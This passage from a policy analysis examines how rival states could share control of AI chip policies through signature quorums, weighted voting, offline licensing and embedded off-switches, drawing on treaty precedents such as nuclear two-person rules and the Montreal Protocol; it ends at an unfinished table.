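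Doing nothing was also safe in all of these systems, because the missile stayed where it was if an officer withheld his key. Anderson recounts a case from the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but he needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. An AI policy that expires is different, because refusing to renew it can shut down useful computers. The nuclear precedents therefore support a veto over new and dangerous activities better than a veto over everything a chip does, and they fit the research-only veto best.

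### Simmons's schemes for treaties

*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty under which an action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team. An ordinary 4-of-n rule would not guarantee this, because four Americans could satisfy it. In Simmons's scheme, no number of people from one side can make up for a missing person on the other. A chip could enforce a similar rule by requiring one signature from each state, with each state splitting its own key domestically.

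Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, lets each nation decide how its own team reaches agreement, as the approver system would. He also addresses how to withdraw an authorisation, the problem that expiry dates are meant to solve on chips. One of his solutions is to change the enabling codes automatically, perhaps once a day, so that old ones stop working.

Unanimity once had a practical advantage, because it was the only rule that rivals knew how to set up without a trusted third party. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) explains it with a vault. Two controllers each secretly enter a random number into the lock, say 472 and 915. The lock adds them digit by digit, ignoring any carried tens, and stores 387 as the combination. A controller who knows only 472 still has just a one in a thousand chance of guessing it.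 The paper then shows how to build more complicated rules by letting each participant split its own number among others it trusts to act for it. Distributed key generation now lets rivals set up a 3-of-5 key directly, so this is no longer a strong reason to prefer unanimity.

The vault also differs from a chip in what its controllers approve. Its combination opens the door whatever their reasons, and anyone who learns it can use it again. A chip's approvers would be consenting to the exact text of one policy, which gives them much more to argue about than whether to open a door.

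### Trusting a monitoring station on a rival's soil

The closest technical precedent comes from verifying limits on nuclear tests. Suppose state A puts a sensor on state B's territory to detect explosions. A worries that B will forge the readings, and B worries that the sensor will send A something besides the readings. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution in which the sensor encrypts its messages with a secret key and B receives only the decryption key. B can read every message but cannot produce a valid one. In one example, every genuine message ends in 16 zero bits, so a random forgery would pass only about once in 65,000 attempts.

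Simmons then extended the idea to several parties in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party contributes its own authentication channel and needs to trust only that channel. Forging the data undetected requires every party's cooperation. This is essentially an n-of-n signature list, except that it protects data coming out of a device, while a chip quorum controls the instructions going in.

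*Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, a 1996 Sandia paper, also recommended public-key authentication for the instructions sent to monitoring stations. The test-ban treaty's secretariat, a shared institution, now authorises changes to how a station operates. States may have found this easier to accept than they would for AI chips, because a bad command would only disrupt a station's measurements, whereas a bad AI policy could shut down a country's data centres.

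Simmons also discovered that a signature can carry a hidden message. In a scheme by Taher Elgamal, the signer of a message m chooses a random number r and produces a signature (x, y) that satisfies m = ux + ry, up to a fixed modulus, where u is the private key. A dishonest signer can replace r with a secret message. An accomplice who knows u can solve the equation and read it, while everyone else sees only a valid signature. Ed25519 and ML-DSA also leave room for such messages. States could inspect every line of a policy before signing it, but they could not rule out that a rival's signature contained instructions for a spy or a tampered device in one of their data centres. However, the simplest version of this method would require the rival to give the accomplice its private key, which would be reckless because that key helps control the world's AI chips.

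## Letting a supermajority of parties change the rules

A treaty could let a supermajority of the parties change the rules over the objections of the rest. With seven signers, for example, the chips could accept any policy with five valid signatures. No government could then block an update by itself, even one that hurt it.

Letting a supermajority change the rules would make it much easier to fix mistakes. If changes needed signatures from five of seven parties, a state that wanted to keep a loophole open would need two others to refuse to sign the patch as well, and they would have little reason to protect a loophole that only their rival could use.

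A supermajority could also update the rules as the technology changes. Suppose better algorithms each year halved the computation needed to reach a given capability. After three years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that once took 8 × 10²⁶. If changes required unanimity, the state that gained most from the outdated cap could block a lower one.

A supermajority might restrain a state that pulled far ahead of the rest. Aarne and Petrie note that some people may want a supermajority to have power over a single state, to counter the concentration of power. If A had such a lead, the other six could approve stricter limits, and A's chips would lock once their old policy expired. This works only while A depends on other states for its chips.

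### How many colluders and refusers a quorum can withstand

The designers of a quorum have to decide the largest number of colluding states, c, that should be unable to pass a harmful policy, and the largest number of refusing states, r, that should be unable to block a necessary one.

To stop c colluders from approving a policy by themselves, the chip must require at least one signature more than they have, so m ≥ c + 1. To let the other states pass an update when r of them refuse, the remaining n − r must be enough to form a quorum, so n − r ≥ m. Together, these conditions give:

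n ≥ m + r ≥ c + r + 1

A 5-of-7 rule withstands up to four colluders and up to two refusers. Four states cannot pass a policy that slows down everyone else's chips, because they are one signature short. If two states refuse a security fix, the other five can still pass it, but a third refusal stops it. Seven is the fewest signers that can meet both limits, since 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so a treaty that had to withstand four colluders and three refusers would need an eighth.

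Under a 5-of-7 rule, four colluding states cannot pass a new policy, but any three can block every update. The rule would therefore not keep the system running if four states were hostile.

Dishonest states could also try to get two conflicting policies approved for the same period, so that different data centres followed different rules. Suppose each honest state signs only the draft it prefers, while a dishonest state can sign both. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the two drafts need ten signatures in total, so at least three of the seven states must sign both. In general, under an m-of-n rule, at least 2m − n states must sign both. The table gives the figures for seven signers.

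| Signatures required | Colluders withstood | Refusers withstood | States that must sign both of two conflicting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Under a 4-of-7 rule, a single state could bring two policies into force by signing both. A 5-of-7 rule is a good default for seven signers because two misbehaving states cannot pass a policy on their own, block an update or get two policies approved, even if they try all three at once.

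These counts assume that states act independently. Suppose A has two close allies among the seven signers and B has one. A's group of three can block any update, but B's group of two cannot. If the two unaligned states side with A's group, the five of them can outvote B and its ally.

### Giving some states more votes

A treaty could also give some parties more votes than others. The chip would store a number of votes beside each public key, add up the votes of the valid signers, and accept the policy if the total reached a quota. Aarne and Petrie suggest that major multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own. They also consider splitting a state's votes among independent representatives who could disagree, but expect governments would make them vote together.

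Suppose states A and B have three votes each, C has two, and D and E have one each, for a total of ten. If the quota is 7, blocking an update takes four votes, because the remaining states then have only six. No state has four votes, so none has a veto. If the quota is 8, blocking takes three votes, so only A and B can each block an update alone.

As with equal votes, a blocking share is the total minus the quota, plus one. At a quota of 7, that is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4 votes. A has only 3, so if it refused, the other four states could pass the update with their seven votes. Aarne and Petrie leave out the "plus one", so their formula gives a blocking share of 3 and wrongly implies that A has a veto.

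States would find it hard to agree on how to allocate votes. If votes depended on the number of AI chips in a country, states could gain influence by building more data centres, an odd incentive in a treaty meant to limit AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give every member the same number of votes to start with, then add more according to its financial contribution. If the treaty did the same, richer states could buy more influence over the rules.

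### Measuring a state's voting power

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a state's support decides whether an update passes. To calculate it, one lists every combination of states that can pass an update and counts the members of each whose withdrawal would make the update fail. A state's index is the number of times it is counted, divided by the total count for all states.

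With five states, there are 32 possible combinations of signatures, including the one in which nobody signs. At a quota of 7, nine of them can pass an update. Seven of these include A, B and at least one other state, and the other two consist of C, D and E with either A or B. The update would fail without A's signature in seven of the nine combinations. The same is true of B in seven, and of C, D and E in three each. The total is 7 + 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 23, so A's index is 7/23, or about 30%.

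At a quota of 8, only five combinations of parties can pass an update, and all of them include both A and B. A and B are each needed in all five, C in three, and D and E in one each, for a total of 15.

| State | Votes | Share of votes | Power at a quota of 7 | Power at a quota of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 13% | 7% |
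| E | 1 | 10% | 13% | 7% |

At a quota of 7, C gains nothing from its extra vote, because D or E could take its place in any combination without changing the result. Raising the quota to 8 makes the extra vote useful but halves the power of D and E.

Raising the quota from 7 to 8 gives A a veto but increases its index only slightly. The index measures each state's share of the total influence, and that total falls because fewer updates pass. The other four states can divide in 16 ways, and A's vote decides the outcome in seven of them at a quota of 7 but in only five at a quota of 8. The number drops because more updates fail even when A supports them.

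The index treats every combination of states as equally likely, which is unrealistic for rivals. If C always votes with A, together they have five votes and can block any update even at a quota of 7. Before signing a treaty, a government should therefore repeat the calculation for each alliance it considers plausible.

### Collusion against one state

At a quota of 7, B can lose a vote only if all four other states unite against it. They could then slow down B's chips, which Aarne and Petrie suggest they might do because of a political disagreement or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. B could prevent this with one reliable ally, since even E's single vote would give them the four votes needed to block a change. C would need both D and E, or one of the larger states.

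A great power would probably not want its data centres to depend on E's loyalty, so it would bargain for enough votes to block updates on its own. The United States can already block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions this way, because they require 85% of the votes and it has a little over 16%.

Belfield considers how the United States and its allies might make decisions in a joint project to develop frontier AI. He concludes that consensus, equal votes and weighted votes all risk either gridlock or decisions against Washington's wishes. He thinks the United States would more likely keep the final say and consult the others. If Washington would not let its allies outvote it, it seems unlikely to give that power to a group that included China.

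This objection is convincing for the largest states, but even if they insist on vetoes, the choice between unanimity and a supermajority still determines whether the other states get them too. At a quota of 8, A and B each have a veto, while C, D and E cannot block anything alone. A and B could fix a loophole with C's support even if D and E refused. Under unanimity, any one of C, D and E could hold up the fix.

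### Uncertainty about who will be in the minority

Aarne and Petrie reply that states might accept the risk if each were unsure enough whether it would be the one the others turned against. A simple calculation shows how much uncertainty this would take.

Suppose a supermajority will one day impose limits on whichever state leads in AI. The leader loses three units of value, and each of the other states gains one. A state with probability p of becoming the leader expects to gain (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, so it benefits from the supermajority rule only if p is below one in four. If five states are equally likely to lead, each expects to gain 0.2 units. A state with an even chance of leading expects to lose one unit, so it would prefer a veto.

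The United States and China currently have good reason to think that one of them will lead, so this argument is more likely to persuade middle powers. It may also persuade a great power that has fallen behind and thinks the other states would side with it against the leader. If the treaty lasts for decades, even the United States and China cannot be sure of their position at the end.

Whether a state benefits from the rule also depends on how much it would lose if outvoted. If it could then return its chips to a permanent baseline ruleset, it might lose one unit instead of three, and would benefit from the rule as long as p was below one half. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would make majority voting easier to accept for this reason, but they doubt that a major state would agree to a system that could shut it out of frontier research indefinitely.

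### Requiring a signature from each rival bloc

Another way to limit collusion is to require a majority that includes certain parties. Suppose seven states have one vote each, with three in A's bloc (including A), two in B's bloc (including B), and two unaligned. A chip could require any four signatures, including at least one from each bloc.

With a plain 4-of-7 rule, A's bloc could pass any policy with the help of one unaligned state. With the extra condition, it would need a signature from B or B's ally. To enforce this, the chip would only have to store each signer's bloc in its table of keys and count the signatures from each bloc separately. The condition excludes only seven of the 64 combinations with at least four signatures, and in six of those seven, nobody from B's bloc has signed.

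B has no veto of its own, so if A could bribe or threaten B's ally into signing, B could not stop the policy. The chip could require signatures from both B and its ally, but then the ally would have a veto too. A great power would probably accept the looser condition only if its allies depended on it more than on its rival.

The condition also depends on the blocs staying the same. If B's ally changed sides, its signature would still count for B's bloc until the parties approved a new table, and A might not want to approve one.

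### Fewer signatures for smaller changes

The number of signatures required could also depend on what the states want to change, as in the tiered rule that Petrie and Aarne suggest. For example, a policy could consist of a program and a short file of numbers. The program would specify which numbers the states could change and by how much. It might let them set the cap on training runs anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP and the update lifetime from one to six months. When the chip received a new file, it would check that every number was allowed and within its range, and then require four of seven signatures. It would require six signatures for a new program.

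Four states could then lower the cap from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in response to a new algorithm, without reopening the rest of the agreement. But they could not require chips to report to a government, because that would take a new program.

Four states could move every number to the end of its range and leave it there, so before approving the program, each state should assume that its rivals will choose the values that hurt it most. A state that could not accept a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP should not agree to a range that includes it. The program could also limit how much one update can change a number, which would give the other states time to object.

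Which numbers the states can change matters just as much. If one of them were the maximum speed of a particular chip model, four states could slow their rival's chips without changing the program. Applying the same limit to every model would help, but a limit that is harmless for most chips could still hurt a state whose data centres relied on one unusual design. The required number of signatures must not be adjustable either, since a bare majority could use it to take over the system.

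### Voting rules in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has rules of both kinds. The original text of *Article 2*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If this fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. In the 1987 version, those parties also had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the chemicals. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it.

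The countries that used these chemicals most therefore had the most influence over the limits. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced the consumption test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries with low consumption and one among all other parties. Suppose 60 of these developing countries and 30 other parties vote. A change needs 60 votes in total, including at least 31 from the developing countries and 16 from the others. It would fail with 75 votes if all the developing countries but only 15 of the others voted in favour.

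This is similar to requiring support from each rival bloc, except that a majority of the group must agree instead of just one member. Neither version gave an individual state a veto, though a state using more than half of the chemicals would have had one under the 1987 rule. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined anyway. So great powers will sometimes join a treaty that lets others tighten their obligations, at least when the limits apply to refrigerants and aerosols.

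The parties to the Montreal Protocol use a slower procedure, amendment, for larger changes such as adding a new chemical. In 1997, their meeting adopted adjustments that took effect after six months and an amendment that needed at least twenty ratifications. A state can decline to ratify an amendment, but it may lose trade as a result. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as an outsider for trade in it, so the parties must stop buying the chemical from that state.

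The parties have used the quicker procedure repeatedly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from meetings in 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. However, the parties seem to rely on consensus rather than votes. *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power (And What It Could Do Next)*, an article from SilverLining, a non-profit that works on climate risks, describes the treaty as operating by unanimous consensus. At one meeting, a holdout on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, kept delegates late into Friday before they reached a decision. The possibility of a vote may encourage holdouts to compromise, but this record gives little indication of how a great power would react if it lost one.

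Scholars disagree about whether such procedures are desirable. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes a concern that states with few diplomatic resources could be bound by obligations without their consent. Other analysts welcome a way around what the survey calls the "tyranny of consensus". The concern about consent would be more serious for AI chips, because a chip would enforce the new policy automatically. A country that loses a vote on ozone still controls its own factories and can break the rules if it accepts the consequences.

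A chip also cannot copy the Montreal rule exactly. The treaty counts only parties present and voting, so a country can abstain without blocking the change. A chip can check only signatures, and a missing one has the same effect as a refusal. The states could create a signed abstention that lowered the required number, but a state that did not respond would still count against the update.

Changing the rules under the treaty is also slow by the standards of AI. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice of it. In that time, at least a year in total, a chip with policies that expire after three months would need four renewals. States could write a similar delay into each policy by giving it a start date, so that a government that had lost the vote would have time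 to prepare or negotiate. But the longer the delay, the less they would gain from being able to change the rules without unanimity.

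## Leaving the signing key with one state or manufacturer

A chipmaker that holds the only signing key can release a fix as soon as its engineers have tested it, without a vote among governments. AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 already get their updates this way, whereas shared control would require a new system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and puts multi-party approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype exists.

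### The case for a single signer

A single signer can react quickly when the risks change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the example of an AI company finding that a typical development method leads to power-seeking systems that could develop bioweapons. A government that licensed the chips by itself could stop renewing licences the same day. Under a treaty that required signatures from five of seven states, it would first have to persuade two other states to refuse.

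Responsibility is also clearer with a single signer. If an update breaks a hospital's computers, everybody knows who signed it and who has to repair it. Each of five signing governments could say it relied on the others' engineers.

The strongest argument for leaving the key with one state is that an exporting state that shares it with a rival needs the rival's consent to enforce its own export controls. For example, the United States would need China's signature to lock American chips that had been smuggled into China and were being used by Chinese companies. US law already lets the Commerce Department approve or block exports of advanced chips without input from Congress, so it is hard to see why the United States would give China a say in enforcing those controls.

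Smuggling is a real problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with the company's chips had reached China illegally, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. He blamed a supply chain that was too complicated to track. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives an estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024 alone. (The group campaigns for tighter controls.)

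### Offline licensing

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed offline licensing in a 2024 report as a way to enforce such controls after a sale. The chip needs a signed licence that covers a limited amount of use, and its owner must get another before it runs out. As with a firmware update, the chip does not need an internet connection. Unlike a policy, the licence only permits the chip to run and doesn't specify what it may compute.

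In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. A stolen cluster of 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that keeps some processor features locked until the customer pays for them.

### An off-switch in thousands of places

Petrie earlier proposed a version of offline licensing that runs in firmware on existing security hardware. It would be the fastest to deploy, but an attacker with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single point. His embedded off-switch instead spreads the license check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip.

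Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Its usage allowance is zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence cannot be reused because it was signed for a different nonce.

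The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden machine with no network connection. How quickly a refusal to renew a licence takes effect therefore depends on how much use each licence allows. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to find another route if communications fail. A government could decide to shut down a data centre within hours, but the chips might run for several more days.

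Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks per chip would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. For 10,000 stolen chips, that would take more than 50 million precise alterations.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against voltage glitches and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as power use. Side-channel attacks matter less for Petrie's main design, because its blocks store only a public key, which isn't secret. But Ansari also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip without the tamper-proof enclosure of the flexHEG design.

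A random nonce also doesn't show where the chip is. A company that had bought 1,000 chips and secretly sent half of them abroad could keep requesting licences for all 1,000 and forward those for the smuggled chips to whoever holds them. To catch this, the licensing authority would also need location checks or inspections.

The nonces create a problem for honest buyers too. The chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes each time it requests licences, which Petrie acknowledges may worry owners of data centres cut off from outside networks. A buyer cannot easily tell random numbers from encrypted secrets. Petrie also describes a block that uses a fixed identifier and a counter instead, mainly because random number generators are hard to verify. A buyer who knew the identifiers could predict what those blocks should send.

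### Thousands of locks with the same key

This redundancy protects against attacks on the chip, but someone who stole the licensing key could sign valid licences for every block. Petrie therefore proposes a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the key, along with hardware security modules and different keys for different batches of chips. He also recommends keeping backups in several places, because the chips would stop permanently if every copy of the key were lost.

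Even the most detailed design for an off-switch does not leave the key with one person or office. But a quorum that protects the key from theft can still leave one state with all the power. Three American agencies could each hold a share of the key, and a buyer in Shanghai would still depend entirely on the US government. Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, and mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. His list of threats includes the theft and deletion of keys, but not the threat a rival state would fear most, which is an authority that refuses licences to a legitimate user.

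States that wanted to share the off-switch through a threshold signature would have to create the joint key before production, because the public key is part of each block's circuit.

Some of Petrie's backup blocks would be even harder to share. In case quantum computers break public-key signatures, he suggests adding blocks that hold the same secret key as the authority. If a group of states acted as the authority, any of them that knew the key could approve licences without the others. To prevent this, each state would need its own secret in every such block, and would have to trust the factory not to copy it.

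### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

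Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, since it wants Chinese companies to replace American chips with domestic ones. But the dispute shows that a regulator's suspicion of an off-switch can make a single signer a political problem, and a declared off-switch would be much harder to defend.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, and its public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." However, it does accept some kinds of control. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tracking leaves the chip running, and Nvidia has distinguished user-controlled software features from hardware backdoors.

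### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is also mainly about finding chips. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them. This could be regular inspections or software that estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach a trusted server.

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under its rules of construction, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not forbid such mechanisms, although CAIS Action Fund presents similar wording as an explicit ban. Another clause preserves the Secretary's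 existing enforcement powers.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, contained wording that called for a study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The June 2026 version no longer lists this, although the Secretary could still study any other method of preventing unauthorised use. The requirements also would not apply to chips in the United States. This exemption makes sense in an export law, but a rival would reject such one-sided control in a treaty.

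The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and by November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers were still circulating revised texts at the end of that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

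### Whether rivals would accept it

Ansari concludes that the main objection to remote shutdown is "political, not technical". Whoever can disable the chips gains leverage over every country that uses them, and many states will find this unacceptable. The technology still needs research and development, but improving it would not remove the objection, because a more reliable off-switch gives its owner more power. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its members and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

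This judgement is plausible, but nobody has tested it with a real offer. Chinese companies evidently still wanted American chips after the H20 dispute. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. This demand doesn't show that the companies would accept depending on a foreign licence to keep the chips running.

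A better test would be to offer the same buyers a slower version of a chip that needs no licence and a faster version that does. Their orders would show how much performance they would give up to remain independent, provided that Beijing let them choose. A purchase for a government's own data centres would be stronger evidence than one by a private company, because the government's own work would depend on a rival's signature. The evidence would be stronger still if Chinese chips of similar quality were available, since a buyer with no alternative may accept terms that it plans to escape later.

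A fall in orders after an exporter introduced licensing would suggest the opposite, especially if the buyers moved to domestic chips. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country.

A treaty requires more than an export sale, because the exporter would have to follow the rules too. If Washington would not run its own frontier data centres on chips that needed a licence from Beijing, it can hardly expect Beijing to accept the reverse.

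### A licence from any one of several states

A compromise suggested in the flexHEG work would keep the off-switch but make it much harder to use against a particular country. Several major states could each issue operating licences, and a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused to license it.

This is an m-of-n rule with m set to 1. For five states, the rules compare as follows.

| Who must sign a licence | Refusals needed to disable a chip | Keys a thief needs to keep it running |
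|---|---|---|
| One designated state | 1, by that state | 1 |
| Any one of five | 5 | 1 |
| Any three of five | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 1, by any state | 5 |

If A stopped licensing chips in B's data centres, B could license them itself. A smaller country without a key could turn to the friendliest major state, so it would have more protection than under a single signer. The off-switch would still work against a criminal group or rogue company that no major government would support.

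This arrangement would do little to enforce A's export controls, because chips smuggled into B could run on B's licences. An exporter would therefore gain much less from it than from holding the only key. A usable key would also be easier to steal, because there would be one in each of five places.

The compromise works only if the licence is the only thing that can expire. Suppose any one state can license a chip, but the chip's policy also expires every three months and needs three of five signatures to extend. Three states could still shut down B's data centres by refusing to extend the policy. The treaty could close this gap by letting any one state extend it, but B could then keep an outdated policy running on its chips indefinitely, even if the other four had found a serious flaw in it.

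## Agreements in which no one can force new rules onto a chip

If a chip's policy never expires and its owner decides whether to install a new one, nobody can shut down B's data centres by refusing to sign a new policy. A thief with the signing keys also cannot push a harmful policy onto chips whose owners decline it. The states would still agree on limits for AI development, but they would check one another and respond to breaches by ordinary political means.

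The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it lets a state respond quickly when another state cheats. Suppose A secretly breaks a limit on training runs and B finds out. If B's chips enforce the limit, B can't start a matching run until an update removes it, and A can refuse to sign that update. If B's chips only report what they compute, B can start its own run the same day. A knows this, so it has less to gain from cheating. Largely for this reason, Aarne and Petrie, who worked out the approver system, conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than binding rules, as long as verification can catch the dangerous activities.

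### Proving what a chip has done

In a verification-based agreement, the chips help their owners prove what was computed but do not block anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Each chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read. When the chip finishes a job, it signs a certificate that identifies the code and data behind the result and could also name the policy the chip was running. A program that both states have inspected then compares the certificates with the agreed rules. The program runs inside protected hardware and outputs only a short answer, such as pass or fail, so B learns whether A complied without seeing A's models.

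A could still cheat by leaving some certificates out, so inspectors would add up the hours the certificates cover. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates cover 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 equal about 417 chips running all month, and A has to show that its chips were idle for that time. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such claims with power meters and other sensors outside the chips.

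If A refuses to prove anything, the other states could presume that it has broken the rules, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. They could then stop complying themselves, impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. If the evidence is ambiguous, they could first ask for an explanation, then inspect more closely, and only later demand a temporary halt.

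The states would still have to compile the list of genuine chips together, because anyone who could add a false key to it could forge certificates.

Missing chips are a harder problem, because A could report 5,000 chips as lost and run them in a secret data centre. Operating licences would make this more difficult, but a rival that issued them could also switch off A's legitimate chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of A's own chips could issue the licences while B monitors all communication with those chips. B would then see every licence but could not refuse one.

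### Rules that can only loosen

Under a ratchet, the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. For example, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could rise to 10²⁷ but never fall to 10²⁵. A chip can easily check that a number has gone up, but checking that a new program is more permissive than the old one in every case would be hard. Aarne and Petrie point out that the states could get nearly the same result by not forcing updates, since owners would install only those that gave them more options.

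The chip would still need to check signatures, because otherwise its owner could write an update that removed the limit. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three states could sign an update that removed the limit from their own chips, so the parties would want a high threshold. A high threshold would also have less of a downside than it does when policies expire, because a state's refusal to sign would only leave the old rules in place.

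The states would give up the power to force anyone to fix a security flaw. An owner who was using the flaw to ignore the cap would have no reason to install the patch, even if the states combined it with a higher cap. The states might have more success by isolating chips that haven't been updated. Aarne and Petrie suggest that research chips could be set to share advanced models only with chips that can prove they run a recent enough version.

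Verification-based agreements are better in this respect, because B can demand proof that A has installed a patch and treat a refusal as a breach. But even if chips cannot return to an older version, A could delay installing an update until everyone else had done so, and would then be the only state able to break the new rules.

A ratchet also rules out new restrictions, so the first policy has to be strict enough for risks that nobody has seen yet. Aarne and Petrie can imagine states accepting this after a major AI accident, when everybody agreed that the danger was real but not on how large it was. The first policy would ban computations above a moderate size, and later ones would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. The new chips would go first to data centres that only run approved models, and research would move to the new chips after a pause. But better algorithms would eventually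 make even computations below the size limit dangerous, and the states could not lower it.

### When keeping the agreement pays

A treaty without binding rules lasts only if its members prefer keeping it to breaking it. Aarne and Petrie model this choice for two rival states or blocs. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and a side that discovers a breach abandons the agreement too.

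They measure every outcome against the status quo under the agreement, which is worth 1. U(W) is how much a state values winning the AI race, so a U(W) of 2 means that winning is twice as good as the status quo. P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war between great powers or the loss of control over AI systems. P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect goes on to win, provided that no catastrophe occurs. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cooperation holds if:

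U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding doom gives 1.35, so a state would gain from cheating only if its chance of winning by cheating, P(W|D), were above 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping its present position would have a U(W) near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might have a U(W) between 2 and 10. The 10% risk is partly based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher in a race without coordination.

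If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie misstate it as 1/U(W), which would be two thirds. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. Above that, the misstated formula makes agreements look safer than they are. When U(W) is 4, it gives a threshold of 25%, but at that threshold a state that was sure of winning would expect 4 × 0.75 = 3 from cheating, three times what it gets from cooperating.

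The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. The table shows how likely a cheating state must be to win before it benefits from cheating, and the risk above which it never benefits.

| U(W) | Highest P(W|D) at a 10% risk of catastrophe | Highest P(W|D) at a 30% risk | Risk above which cheating never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
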